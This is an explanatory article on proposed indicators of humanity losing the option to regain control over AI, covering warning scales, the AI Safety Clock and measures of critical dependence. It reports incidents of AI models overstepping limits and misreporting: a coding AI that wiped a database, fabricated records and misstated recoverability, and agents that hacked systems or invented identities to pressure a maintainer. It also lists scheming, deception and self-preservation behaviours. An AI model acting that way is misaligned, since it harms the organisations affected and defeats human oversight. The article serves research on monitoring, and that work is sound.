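# Proposed real-time indicators that humanity is losing the option to regain control over AI

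## What does it mean to lose the option to regain control over AI?

In AI safety research and policy, "loss of control" usually refers to situations in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Much of the writing on it concerns dramatic cases, such as a system that copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown. Control could also be lost gradually. People might keep every formal power over AI, including the legal right to switch it off, while their hospitals, ports and ministries become unable to work without it. They would then have lost the option to regain control, which is the practical ability to notice a problem with AI, decide to act, stop or correct the systems, and cope without them. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so researchers have proposed indicators of it, from the results of shutdown drills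 to counts of the decisions that officials leave to machines.

### Competing definitions

There is no single agreed definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a loss-of-control playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the older phrase left it open whether a scenario would count as loss of control if recovery were possible but very difficult and expensive, a case the newer phrase includes.

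*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as occurring when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition does not depend on whether humans can regain control, so an AI system that did grave damage for an hour before engineers shut it down could qualify, though it would not under the Safety Report's definition.

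The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is wider still, and covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding AI that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident fits the code of practice's wording because nobody could reliably direct the system, but it doesn't fit the Safety Report's because control was easy to regain.

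Stix and colleagues described loss of control in degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could estimate the economic cost of only 12. They classified those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The resulting scale has three levels. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about 1.4 billion US dollars. "Bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Persistence is the dimension that bears on regaining control, but the literature gave too little detail to measure it separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. They also left human disempowerment out of scope.

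The most useful word in these definitions for measurement is the Safety Report's "costly", because it treats recovery as a matter of degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds a response framework on this idea. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system and recovering afterwards. If it would be impossible, the only useful work is to make changes beforehand so that recovery becomes possible, even if costly. A measure that tracked how costly recovery had become would warn of movement towards the point where it is impossible.

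### Being in control, and being able to get control back

These definitions all concern control of AI systems, but Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as people's ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, a town whose AI-run waterworks never fails is in control of its water supply. But years of good service are no evidence about whether the town could still get clean water if something went wrong with the AI.

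People can also lose control for a while without losing the option to regain it, as the people with the wiped database did.

Whether people still have the option to regain control over AI depends on what would happen if they tried. This is much harder to observe than present control, because someone has to try, in an exercise or a real emergency, or infer the answer from evidence such as staffing and spare equipment. The answer also depends on who is trying. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a company may be able to withdraw an AI system that its customers, or a government on another continent, cannot.

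### Four conditions that must all hold

The option exists only while all of the following are true:

1. People notice that something is wrong.
2. They decide to act, which takes both authority and agreement.
3. They can stop the systems or correct them.
4. They can bear the cost of doing without the systems for as long as necessary.

Noticing, deciding and stopping resemble the steps described in other work. Chin and colleagues describe a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards might fail, list detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so the decision could stall while the people in charge spend the critical hours arguing about whether they are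 in an emergency.

Neither sequence includes withstanding the harm a shutdown would cause, though Sienicki and Sienicki do treat dependence as a separate obstacle to shutdown. Withstanding that harm should be its own step because it affects the decision to shut down. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. The harm could be enormous, since the most drastic measures in the framework include shutting down power infrastructure, which could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

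Strength in one condition cannot make up for the absence of another. If an assessor scored a country 1 out of 1 for noticing, deciding and stopping, but 0 for bearing the cost, its average would be 0.75, yet it would have no option to regain control. Milder weaknesses also compound. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding in an emergency, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66 per cent of the time. In practice the conditions depend on one another, so with the same individual chances, the chance of all four holding could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent.

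Suppose a container port buys an AI scheduler to assign ships to berths, cranes to ships and lorries to time slots. The harbour master has full legal authority over it, and a technician can switch it off in a minute. Ten years later both are still true, but the planners who once did the job by hand have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the port has taken on more traffic than its human team ever handled. If the scheduler starts making bad plans, the harbour master can order it off, but the staff cannot plan even one day's traffic without it. Ships queue offshore, food spoils, and nearby hospitals run short of supplies. The time the port needs to bring back manual planning is the restoration time, and the time before the harm becomes unacceptable is the maximum tolerable outage. If the restoration time is not shorter than the maximum tolerable outage, the port turns the scheduler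 back on even though its plans are still bad.

The port plainly fails the condition of being able to bear the consequences of a shutdown. Its ability to notice problems has probably weakened too, since staff who cannot draw up a plan are poorly placed to see that one is subtly wrong. A harbour master who knows what a shutdown would do will also want very strong evidence before ordering it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general case, in which an organisation keeps legal authority and physical access but still finds it difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, because independent fallback systems, retained expertise and well-rehearsed transitions all make interruption less disruptive. A port that ran by hand one day a month would have a far better option to regain control, even with the same scheduler and off switch.

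### The point of no return

The option to regain control may shrink and recover many times. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer recover it, even if no disaster is visible yet. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the phrase for the day people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and argued that this could happen well before any AI held political power. In one of his examples, which doesn't require superhuman AI, weak and narrow systems spread through the economy, and the money they make creates so much political opposition to restrictions that nobody can slow development or keep AI out of positions of power.

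Gabriel Alfour, who writes on AI policy, distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a soft one, when people will not want to turn them off because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military or people's own affections. He expects the soft one to come first and to be about as hard to reverse. One objection is that political will comes and goes, so people who are unwilling to act this year may be willing next year. Alfour replies that political will has preconditions, and that institutions can become so captive that no independent will to govern remains. He finds it hard to imagine any G20 country leading a fight to ban superintelligence today, though he thinks it was conceivable in the past. This is a judgement about the current political mood, and it would be proved wrong if one G20 government led such a fight.

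In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes an earlier threshold, a moment that is hard to perceive. After it passes, AI will reach the level at which humans lose control sooner than researchers can solve the problem of controlling it. Most of the people Russell talks to think that moment has passed. But how long either will take is a guess, and informal conversations with colleagues cannot establish which will happen first.

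Any date for a point of no return also depends on which remedies are available. A port whose retired planners still live nearby can regain control for longer than one whose planners have died. Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, and that this loss may have already begun.

### Leading indicators, lagging indicators and gaming

An indicator is a repeatable observation that gives evidence about something nobody can observe directly. A leading indicator moves before the change it is meant to reveal, and a lagging indicator moves only after it. At the port, the number of staff who have planned a full day's traffic by hand in the past year is a leading indicator, because it falls while everything still runs smoothly. Losses during an outage are a lagging indicator. Faster world economic growth may be another, as the Center on Long-Term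 Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators as one way the sensing part of a control loop fails.

Lagging indicators tend to be more convincing than leading ones, which puts regulators in a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described decades ago. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises it, people know too little about a technology's effects early on to manage them, and by the time they know enough, groups that benefit from the technology obstruct control. Leading indicators provide earlier but weaker evidence. For example, a fall in the number of trained planners does not prove that the port would stop working without its scheduler, and the scheduler's supplier will use that uncertainty to dispute the warning.

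Gaming means improving an indicator's reading without improving the thing it stands for. Suppose a regulator requires every port to pass a switch-off drill each quarter. A port can hold its drills on quiet Sundays with two ships in the harbour and truthfully report a perfect record. Drill results tracked readiness well enough while ports had no reason to pick their dates. Sienicki and Sienicki state formally that a measurable proxy *M* may correlate with the true target *V* under ordinary conditions, yet the policy that maximises *M* may fail to maximise *V*. Not every proxy fails this way, and finding out which ones do requires testing each under the pressure it will face in use.

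### Why figures about AI itself fall short

Tests of capability show what AI systems can do. Sienicki and Sienicki write the underlying problem as a gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

between the consequential capabilities of AI at time *t* and the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can actually carry out the subtraction. Even as shorthand it shows what a capability score leaves out. The gap can stay the same while capability climbs, if control keeps pace, and it can widen while capability stands still, if control decays. The port's scheduler need not have become any cleverer in those ten years.

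Records of misbehaviour show what AI systems do against people's wishes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists signs such as concealing reasoning from inspection tools and getting around shutdown mechanisms. These signs matter because they affect whether people could notice a problem and stop the system. But the scheduler never disobeyed anyone. And Gardels reports that one of OpenAI's models hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Even after misbehaviour that serious, people can still regain control if they find out quickly, can cut the model off and do not need it.

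Statistics on AI use are the easiest to collect, but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because they don't show whether people could still do the work themselves. Two ports that ran the same AI scheduler for the same number of hours would have identical figures, even if one practised manual planning every month and the other had no planners left.

### Sudden and gradual loss

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes under loss of control both people passively ceding it and AI systems actively undermining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on active loss and mentions passive loss, which comes through over-reliance on AI, in a footnote. Whether a loss is active or passive doesn't determine how fast it happens, as Gruetzemacher's examples of "accidental" losses show. In these, no AI is trying to escape control. One example is long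 overdependence, during which people lose survival skills, and this might take decades. Another is a crowd of AI systems competing for energy or money so fast that they deplete critical infrastructure before anyone can intervene, perhaps within minutes. This difference in speed is what matters for measurement.

A sudden loss of the option to regain control may begin and end between two readings of any statistic, so trend lines would not warn of it. People can measure readiness in advance: how quickly operators would detect a fault, who may order a shutdown outside working hours, how long the shutdown takes, and how long services last afterwards. Drills provide these measurements, but the results become outdated as systems change. If a port passes a drill in spring and replaces its scheduler in summer, the spring result is weak evidence of how well it could handle a fault in the new one.

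Gradual loss of control is hard to detect because each reading looks much like the last. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control may go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, and suggests methods akin to longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over years. Such a study needs fixed definitions and a baseline from when people could still do the work unaided. It also needs a way to tell harmful displacement from useful assistance, since a shrinking planning department looks the same in both cases. The paper lists making this distinction among the open research problems.

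A slow loss can also make a fast one possible. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears, such as a misaligned goal or a malfunction. A society could drift into that state over years without suffering any harm, just as a port can operate for years without planners until its scheduler fails. The port's managers can run a drill to learn the minimum number of planners they need, and count their planners each year to see how fast they are approaching it.

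## What do existing warning schemes watch, and what do they miss?

Detecting humanity's loss of control over AI takes measures that work across many organisations and countries, and researchers have proposed several since 2024. Some track misbehaviour by AI systems, while others track how much of the economy and culture AI has taken over. None directly measures whether people could still manage without AI.

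### A warning scale for AI behaviour

The think tank behind the most detailed scale, the Institute for Security and Technology, adapted a method from military intelligence called indications and warning. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the preparations an enemy would make before attacking, such as moving troops or readying missiles, and then looked for evidence of them. Having the list in advance also let governments plan their responses in advance. In February 2026 Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly replaced the enemy's preparations with seven behaviours of AI systems:

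- Scheming: secretly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to be aligned.
- Manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable users or poorly supervised settings.
- Deception: systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what the operators allowed.
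- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.
- Drift: gradually losing alignment during use.

The Institute calls these behaviours "indicators" and each documented case an "indication". It found indications of all seven across experiments, academic research and products in use.

The method suits armies better than AI in one respect. Analysts knew that an army needs fuel and ammunition before it can attack. Nobody has yet seen people permanently lose control of AI, so we don't know which of the seven behaviours would precede such a loss, if any. The Institute acknowledges that control could fail in ways nobody has foreseen.

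The framework sorts the evidence into six levels:

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more behaviours in the same system |
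| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections failing, harm at scale |

The authors declined to say which level the world had reached, but their evidence rules out Levels 0 and 1 because it includes documented cases in products people were already using.

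The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) assigned Level 2 to three recent sets of incidents but did not rate the world as a whole. The first was the Hugging Face hack. In the second, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during Anthropic's evaluations. In the third, agents took 17 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

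The Level 2 rating is hard to reconcile with the scale. In the most serious of the UK cases, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. The Institute for Security and Technology identified three of its seven behaviours in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three behaviours in a single case is a sign of Level 4. The lower rating could be defended because the agent was taking part in a test and the UK institute found no evidence of harm. But the scale doesn't specify how many of a level's signs an incident must show, so two careful analysts could rate the same incident two levels apart.

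This ambiguity also affects incidents that people can easily contain. The coding AI that wiped a production database then fabricated over 4,000 user records to hide the damage, and wrongly told its operators that they couldn't restore the data. The Institute for Security and Technology linked this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore showed those three behaviours, along with concealment and real harm. These are all signs of Level 4, although people contained the incident quickly.

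### How much warning does the scale give?

Level 5 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale gives no warning, because by then people have already lost control. Level 4 may not give much either. The Institute accepts that systems at Level 4 may already be widely used and could act too fast for people to contain them. The scale also includes a threshold beyond which people cannot make the systems safe again without destructive measures. Most of the useful warning must therefore come from Levels 1 to 3. But the levels have no durations attached, so Level 2 could come ten years or a week before Level 5.

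Slow reporting uses up some of this time. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs in late July 2026, it found six in which Claude had reached outside systems without authorisation. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the earliest dated from April. That evidence was therefore about three months old. OpenAI's agents planned the Hugging Face hack in early May, more than two months before Hugging Face disclosed it.

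The scale also leaves out human dependence on AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening. But the scale's seven behaviours are all things AI systems do, so it doesn't measure what is happening to the people who oversee them. If every AI system were as obedient as the port's scheduler, the scale would stay at Level 0 even after the last human planner had retired.

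### Looking for evidence in public sources

The Institute's scale relies heavily on incidents that companies and testers choose to disclose. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) proposed that independent groups look for signs themselves, using the methods that investigators and cybersecurity analysts apply to public information. After interviewing 14 experts, they listed 12 kinds of observable trace and rated how feasible each is to collect and how useful it would be for detection.

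The only two traces that rated high on both were the transcripts users post online when an AI system disobeys or manipulates them, and output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires. The interviewees had the most confidence in network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, though this traffic is harder to collect. An agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of these providers each time it reasons, but an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers would leave much less for outsiders to find.

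The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected and analysed more than 183,000 transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, Bollinger and colleagues report. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period. These results are good evidence that outsiders can find such incidents without a company's help, but weaker evidence of how fast scheming is spreading, because a monthly count can also rise when more people use AI agents or post about them.

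Bollinger and colleagues consider two ways of losing control. An AI agent might escape and gather resources for itself, or an agent that an institution deliberately installed might go beyond what its operators intended. They would prioritize detecting the second because AI already has the capabilities it requires. They also found that when agents prove useful, people check their work less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Detecting this requires observing people as well as AI.

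One of their 12 traces might have picked up the port's decline. It consists of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which can show that an institution is changing how it works. They rated these records highly feasible to collect but only moderately useful. They also acknowledge that public sources cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has validated their methods on a confirmed case.

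### Measuring AI's influence on society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI replaces that participation, people could lose influence even while they vote and shop as before. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another, since economic power shapes both culture and politics.

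They therefore propose measures for all three areas. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Their cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI. For politics, they would track AI's role in legal processes and policymaking, how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. The complexity measure would need a baseline from before AI, because legislators were already writing incomprehensible tax codes then.

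*Memetic Capture* (2026) turns the cultural part into an index with four components: production, selection, participation and diversity. The production score is

$$\pi_p = 1 - \sum_d \alpha_d A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is AI's share of production in a cultural domain $d$ and $\alpha_d$ is the weight of that domain. If AI made 80 per cent of new music and 20 per cent of new novels, and the two domains had equal weight, the score would be 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether or not human musicians could still make the other 80 per cent of the music.

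Two of the other components also have flaws. The diversity score compares the variety of AI-generated culture with that of human culture, and reaches its maximum of 1 when AI's output is at least as varied, so a culture in which people no longer made anything could still score 1. The selection score measures how much of what audiences see is chosen under meaningful human oversight. Oversight counts as meaningful only if a person can override the algorithm and the documented rate of overrides is above a set minimum. An editor could game this by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

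Joep Storm's website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with related news. Having these measures in one public place makes them easier to follow over time, but they don't show whether people could take a function back from AI.

### The AI Safety Clock

The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, expresses the danger as a number of minutes to midnight. Midnight is the tipping point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight, could do significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. A year later, after its largest single jump, it stood at 20 minutes (IMD, 2025). The latest reading, announced in March 2026, is 18 minutes (IMD, 2026).

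IMD sets the clock by assessing how sophisticated and autonomous AI is, how far it can act in the physical world, and how well governments and companies regulate it. Its software tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts then weigh the evidence. The software is proprietary, and IMD's explanation of its method includes no rule for converting the evidence into minutes. Another team using the same news feeds could therefore set the clock to a different time, and nobody could show which setting was right.

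The role of judgement is clearest when the clock moves for political reasons. IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) explains that the veto of a California AI safety bill moved the clock closer to midnight, while the European Union's AI Act moved it back. Both are reasonable judgements about where policy is heading, but passing a law does not by itself give anyone a working off switch or a trained replacement for an AI system. The clock also moves closer to midnight as AI spreads into critical infrastructure, whether or not the operators keep a manual fallback.

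IMD presents the clock as a way to start discussions and does not claim to predict anything. The clock may work well for that purpose, but it is a weak indicator because an indicator has to be a repeatable observation.

### Why adoption is not the same as disempowerment

Many proposed measures count how much people use AI. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who used AI to write all their code would not necessarily be less powerful in any important sense, and many people would welcome the extra work AI was doing. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how to tell assistance from displacement.

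Adoption figures still have some use despite this objection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, describes how adoption could turn into disempowerment. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, even if their work reflects human values less well. More and more important work could then drift away from those values, even though a person took part in all of it. Adoption figures would show how common such teams were, but finding the drift would require examining the work itself.

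*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and other social research. It also offers several alternatives, including checking whether human overseers catch planted errors and measuring how well people can predict the important features of what a system will do. For example, an artist who prompts an image generator mostly chooses among results they did not foresee, whereas a painter can realise a particular vision. At the port, the harbour master could ask staff each month to predict parts of the next day's plan. If their predictions got worse, they would probably also be getting worse at noticing bad plans. Good predictions would not prove that staff had control, since people can predict the tides without being able to stop them.

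Another option is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. This costs little and could reveal problems that usage figures don't show, such as programmers approving code they no longer understand. But people can be wrong about their own abilities. For example, a planner who last scheduled a ship by hand eight years ago may sincerely believe they still could.

The post also suggests formal measures of power. The basic idea is to ask how well someone could achieve many different goals from their current position. In simplified form,

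$$\text{Power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[V_g(s)\right],$$

where $V_g(s)$ is the best result the person could achieve for goal $g$ when starting from situation $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over all the goals considered.

This kind of measure could help distinguish assistance from dependence if researchers calculated it twice, once with the AI running and once with it off. Suppose two ports each score 0.9 with their AI schedulers on. With the schedulers off, the port that practises manual planning scores 0.6 and the other scores 0.1. Adoption figures would not show this difference, and neither would a score calculated only with the AI on.

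People can have formal power without knowing how to use it. The post gives the example of someone who receives a remote control for the universe without being told what the buttons do. They could in theory achieve almost anything, but they would not be very empowered. Calculating power this way also requires a model of what people could do in each situation, which might be feasible for a port but is far beyond anyone's ability for a whole country.

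### Which of the four conditions do the schemes cover?

The existing schemes cover the four conditions for regaining control very unevenly.

| Scheme | Noticing | Deciding | Stopping | Bearing the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | Documented misbehaviour by AI | Levels that could trigger a response | AI's resistance to shutdown, but not operators' ability to stop it | Not measured |
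| Bollinger and colleagues | Public traces of misbehaviour and drift | Not measured | Not measured | Indirect clues in budgets and procurement |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Complexity of laws, as a rough guide to understanding | Whether democratic mechanisms still work | Not measured | AI's share of activity, with or without a fallback |
| *Tracking AI Influence* | AI's growing influence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
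| IMD | General trends in AI | Regulation, by expert judgement | Not measured | Not measured |

Existing warning schemes focus most on noticing misbehaviour, but mainly misbehaviour that leaves a trace. An AI scheduler whose plans get slightly worse every month breaks no rules and produces no strange transcript for users to post. Experienced planners are the most likely to catch the decline, but none of these schemes tracks how many there are.

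If governments agreed in advance what to do at each of the Institute's levels, the levels could help people decide how to respond, and might supply the emergency thresholds that Somani and colleagues found missing. Analysts would also have to agree on which level applies, and the August incidents suggest they might not. Rehearsals provide more direct evidence about decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two in 2025, using a scenario in which a leading AI company loses control of a system. It concluded that monitoring and response arrangements lag well behind what AI can do.

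Existing warning schemes miss basic facts about stopping a particular AI system: who can switch it off, whether they can do it at three in the morning, and how long it takes. Testing whether a system accepts shutdown in a laboratory doesn't establish any of these facts.

The largest gap in existing warning schemes is that they don't measure how much harm it would do to stop using AI. The budget and procurement records that Bollinger and colleagues suggest come closest to filling this gap. Years before a port's AI scheduler failed, for example, they could show that the port had cut its training budget and stopped hiring planners, though not how many ships the remaining staff could handle by hand.

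## How can the dependence of essential services on AI be measured?

A useful measure of dependence compares how long people can tolerate losing a service with how long they would need to restore it without AI, because the harm from an AI shutdown depends largely on these two times. Most towns could manage for a week without an AI system that plans bin collections, but not without one that runs the water supply.

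### Use, reliance and critical dependence

A hospital uses AI if AI does any of its work, such as typing up doctors' notes. It relies on AI if its work would be noticeably worse without AI. For example, if the software that reads its X-rays stopped working, radiologists might have to work weekends and patients might wait longer for results. The hospital is critically dependent on AI if losing AI would stop an essential function, or make it unacceptably bad, and staff could not restore that function before the harm became unacceptable.

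Financial regulators use a related concept, the critical AI service. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) defines this as a service "whose failure or disruption could significantly impair" a financial firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet its main legal obligations. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, treats how easily the service can be replaced as a separate question. Critical dependence includes both, because a vital service may pose little danger if staff can take over from the AI within a minute.

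### Building the measure

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the functions that society cannot safely lose, such as supplying water or dispatching ambulances.
2. Find out which of them would stop, or become unacceptably bad, if their AI stopped.
3. For each of those, estimate the maximum tolerable outage, $M$, and the restoration time without AI, $R$.
4. Report the share of all the listed functions for which $R$ is greater than $M$.

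Governments can base the list on existing work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has identified 55 "National Critical Functions", which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* cites in its work on life-safety services. Listing functions works better than listing organisations, because a water company might use AI only for billing.

The second step is harder because some dependence is indirect. A control room may run no AI itself but buy its demand forecasts from a company that does. The Financial Stability Board suggests counting the outside software that relies on AI and looking at the maps some banks already keep of what their critical operations depend on.

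Suppose AI runs a water utility's pumps and treatment works. The water in its towers lasts 4 hours, so $M$ is 4 hours. Calling in enough people to run the works by hand takes 30 hours, so $R$ is 30 hours. If the AI failed, the town would have no water for 26 hours, so the utility is critically dependent on AI. It could fix this by keeping a trained crew on site who can take over within 4 hours. It could also build more towers, but would need more than seven times its present storage.

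The table applies the same test to five imaginary functions, all of which use AI.

| Function | Effect of losing AI | Maximum tolerable outage | Restoration time | Critically dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Stops | 4 hours | 30 hours | Yes |
| Ambulance dispatch | Stops | 3 minutes | 1 minute | No |
| Benefit payments | Stops | 3 days | 2 days | No |
| Port scheduling | Stops | 5 days | 3 months | Yes |
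| Flood forecasting | Slightly less accurate | Not needed | Not needed | No |

An adoption survey would put this society at 100 per cent, because all five functions use AI. Four of the five would stop without it (80 per cent), but only two are critically dependent on it, so the measure gives 40 per cent. Ambulance dispatch has by far the shortest tolerable outage, but it is not critically dependent because human dispatchers are in the room to take over.

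A single percentage can hide large improvements. If the water utility cut its restoration time from 30 hours to 5, the town would be without water for 1 hour instead of 26, but the share would stay at 40 per cent. Publishing the gap between $R$ and $M$ for each function would show the improvement. Weighting the functions by the number of people they serve would also help, since an unweighted share counts a small port and a capital city's water supply equally.

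The inputs are also uncertain. A manager may estimate a restoration time of 3 hours, but it could take longer if the only person who knows the pump settings is on holiday. A timed test of manual operation is much better evidence than an estimate, especially where staff have lost practice. The tolerable outage also varies, since towers that last 4 hours in spring may last 2 in a heatwave.

"Restored" should mean working at an acceptable level under current conditions, which may be more demanding than they were before AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that firms that don't adopt AI may be less able to manage risks such as fraud. If criminals use AI to forge documents, a bank could bring back its old manual checks and still let fraud through.

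Estimates made one service at a time can also be badly wrong when several services fail together. For example, five water utilities might share one emergency crew that needs 30 hours at each. Each utility would truthfully report a recovery time of 30 hours, but if all five stopped at once, the last town would wait 150 hours for its water.

### Two suppliers, one model

Services often fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose a hospital buys triage software from one vendor and a backup from another, but both products rely on the same AI model, so a failure of that model would disable both. If each product were down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be down together only 0.01 per cent of the time. If the shared model caused all the downtime, both would be down together 1 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often.

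Counting suppliers misses this, and so does the standard index of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

If ten vendors each have a tenth of the market for triage software, $H$ calculated by vendor is 0.1, which looks fairly competitive. If eight of them use one model and the other two use another, $H$ for the same market calculated by model is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If both models run on one company's cloud, $H$ calculated by cloud provider is 1, the highest possible value.

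The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. It suggests counting the critical services that depend on a single provider or on "closely connected" ones, and tracing suppliers' own suppliers. It considers this dependence one of the hardest areas to assess, because financial firms have little ability to monitor AI companies.

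Concentration is less dangerous if customers can quickly do without a monopoly supplier, so the Board also proposes estimating the cost and time of switching between AI services. This comes close to measuring restoration time, but switching to another AI service is different from managing without AI. The water utility might be able to move to another vendor in 3 hours, which is soon enough if one vendor's product breaks. That wouldn't help if both vendors used the same faulty model, or if the authorities had to withdraw all advanced AI while investigating a danger common to many models. The share of critically dependent functions should therefore be calculated separately for the loss of one product, one underlying model and all advanced AI.

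Models from different companies can fail at the same time. Slater-Robins (2026) reported in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of around two to three hours in early September 2026. A service that could run for four hours without AI would have kept running, but one that could last only 30 minutes would have failed even if it had a contract with each company.

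Outages like this are useful natural experiments. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. This is evidence that some investors relied on ChatGPT, but markets kept working, so it doesn't show critical dependence. A three-hour outage also provides little evidence of what would happen on the second day of a longer one.

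Firms can reduce their dependence on suppliers by running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. The service then keeps running even if the supplier goes bankrupt or offline. But if the model has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, and the developer can't switch those copies off.

### Dependence in both directions

AI also depends on some of the essential services that use it. Data centres need electricity, many need water for cooling, and their customers can reach them only through telecoms networks. Suppose a storm blacks out a region where the grid operator can restore power in 10 hours with AI or 30 by hand, but the data centre running the AI has backup fuel for only 8 hours. The AI would stop before power returned, and staff would have to finish by hand. The operator may have reported a restoration time of 10 hours in good faith, but the true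 figure could be much closer to 30.

To find such problems, analysts have to map which functions depend on which others and look for loops. In every loop, people must be able to restart at least one function without the others. Some of this work has begun, with US Energy Department officials using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

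Several organisations warn that failures could spread around these loops. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that data centre interruptions could endanger vital national functions and cascade into other critical systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, partly because a single attack on it could affect many industries (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026).

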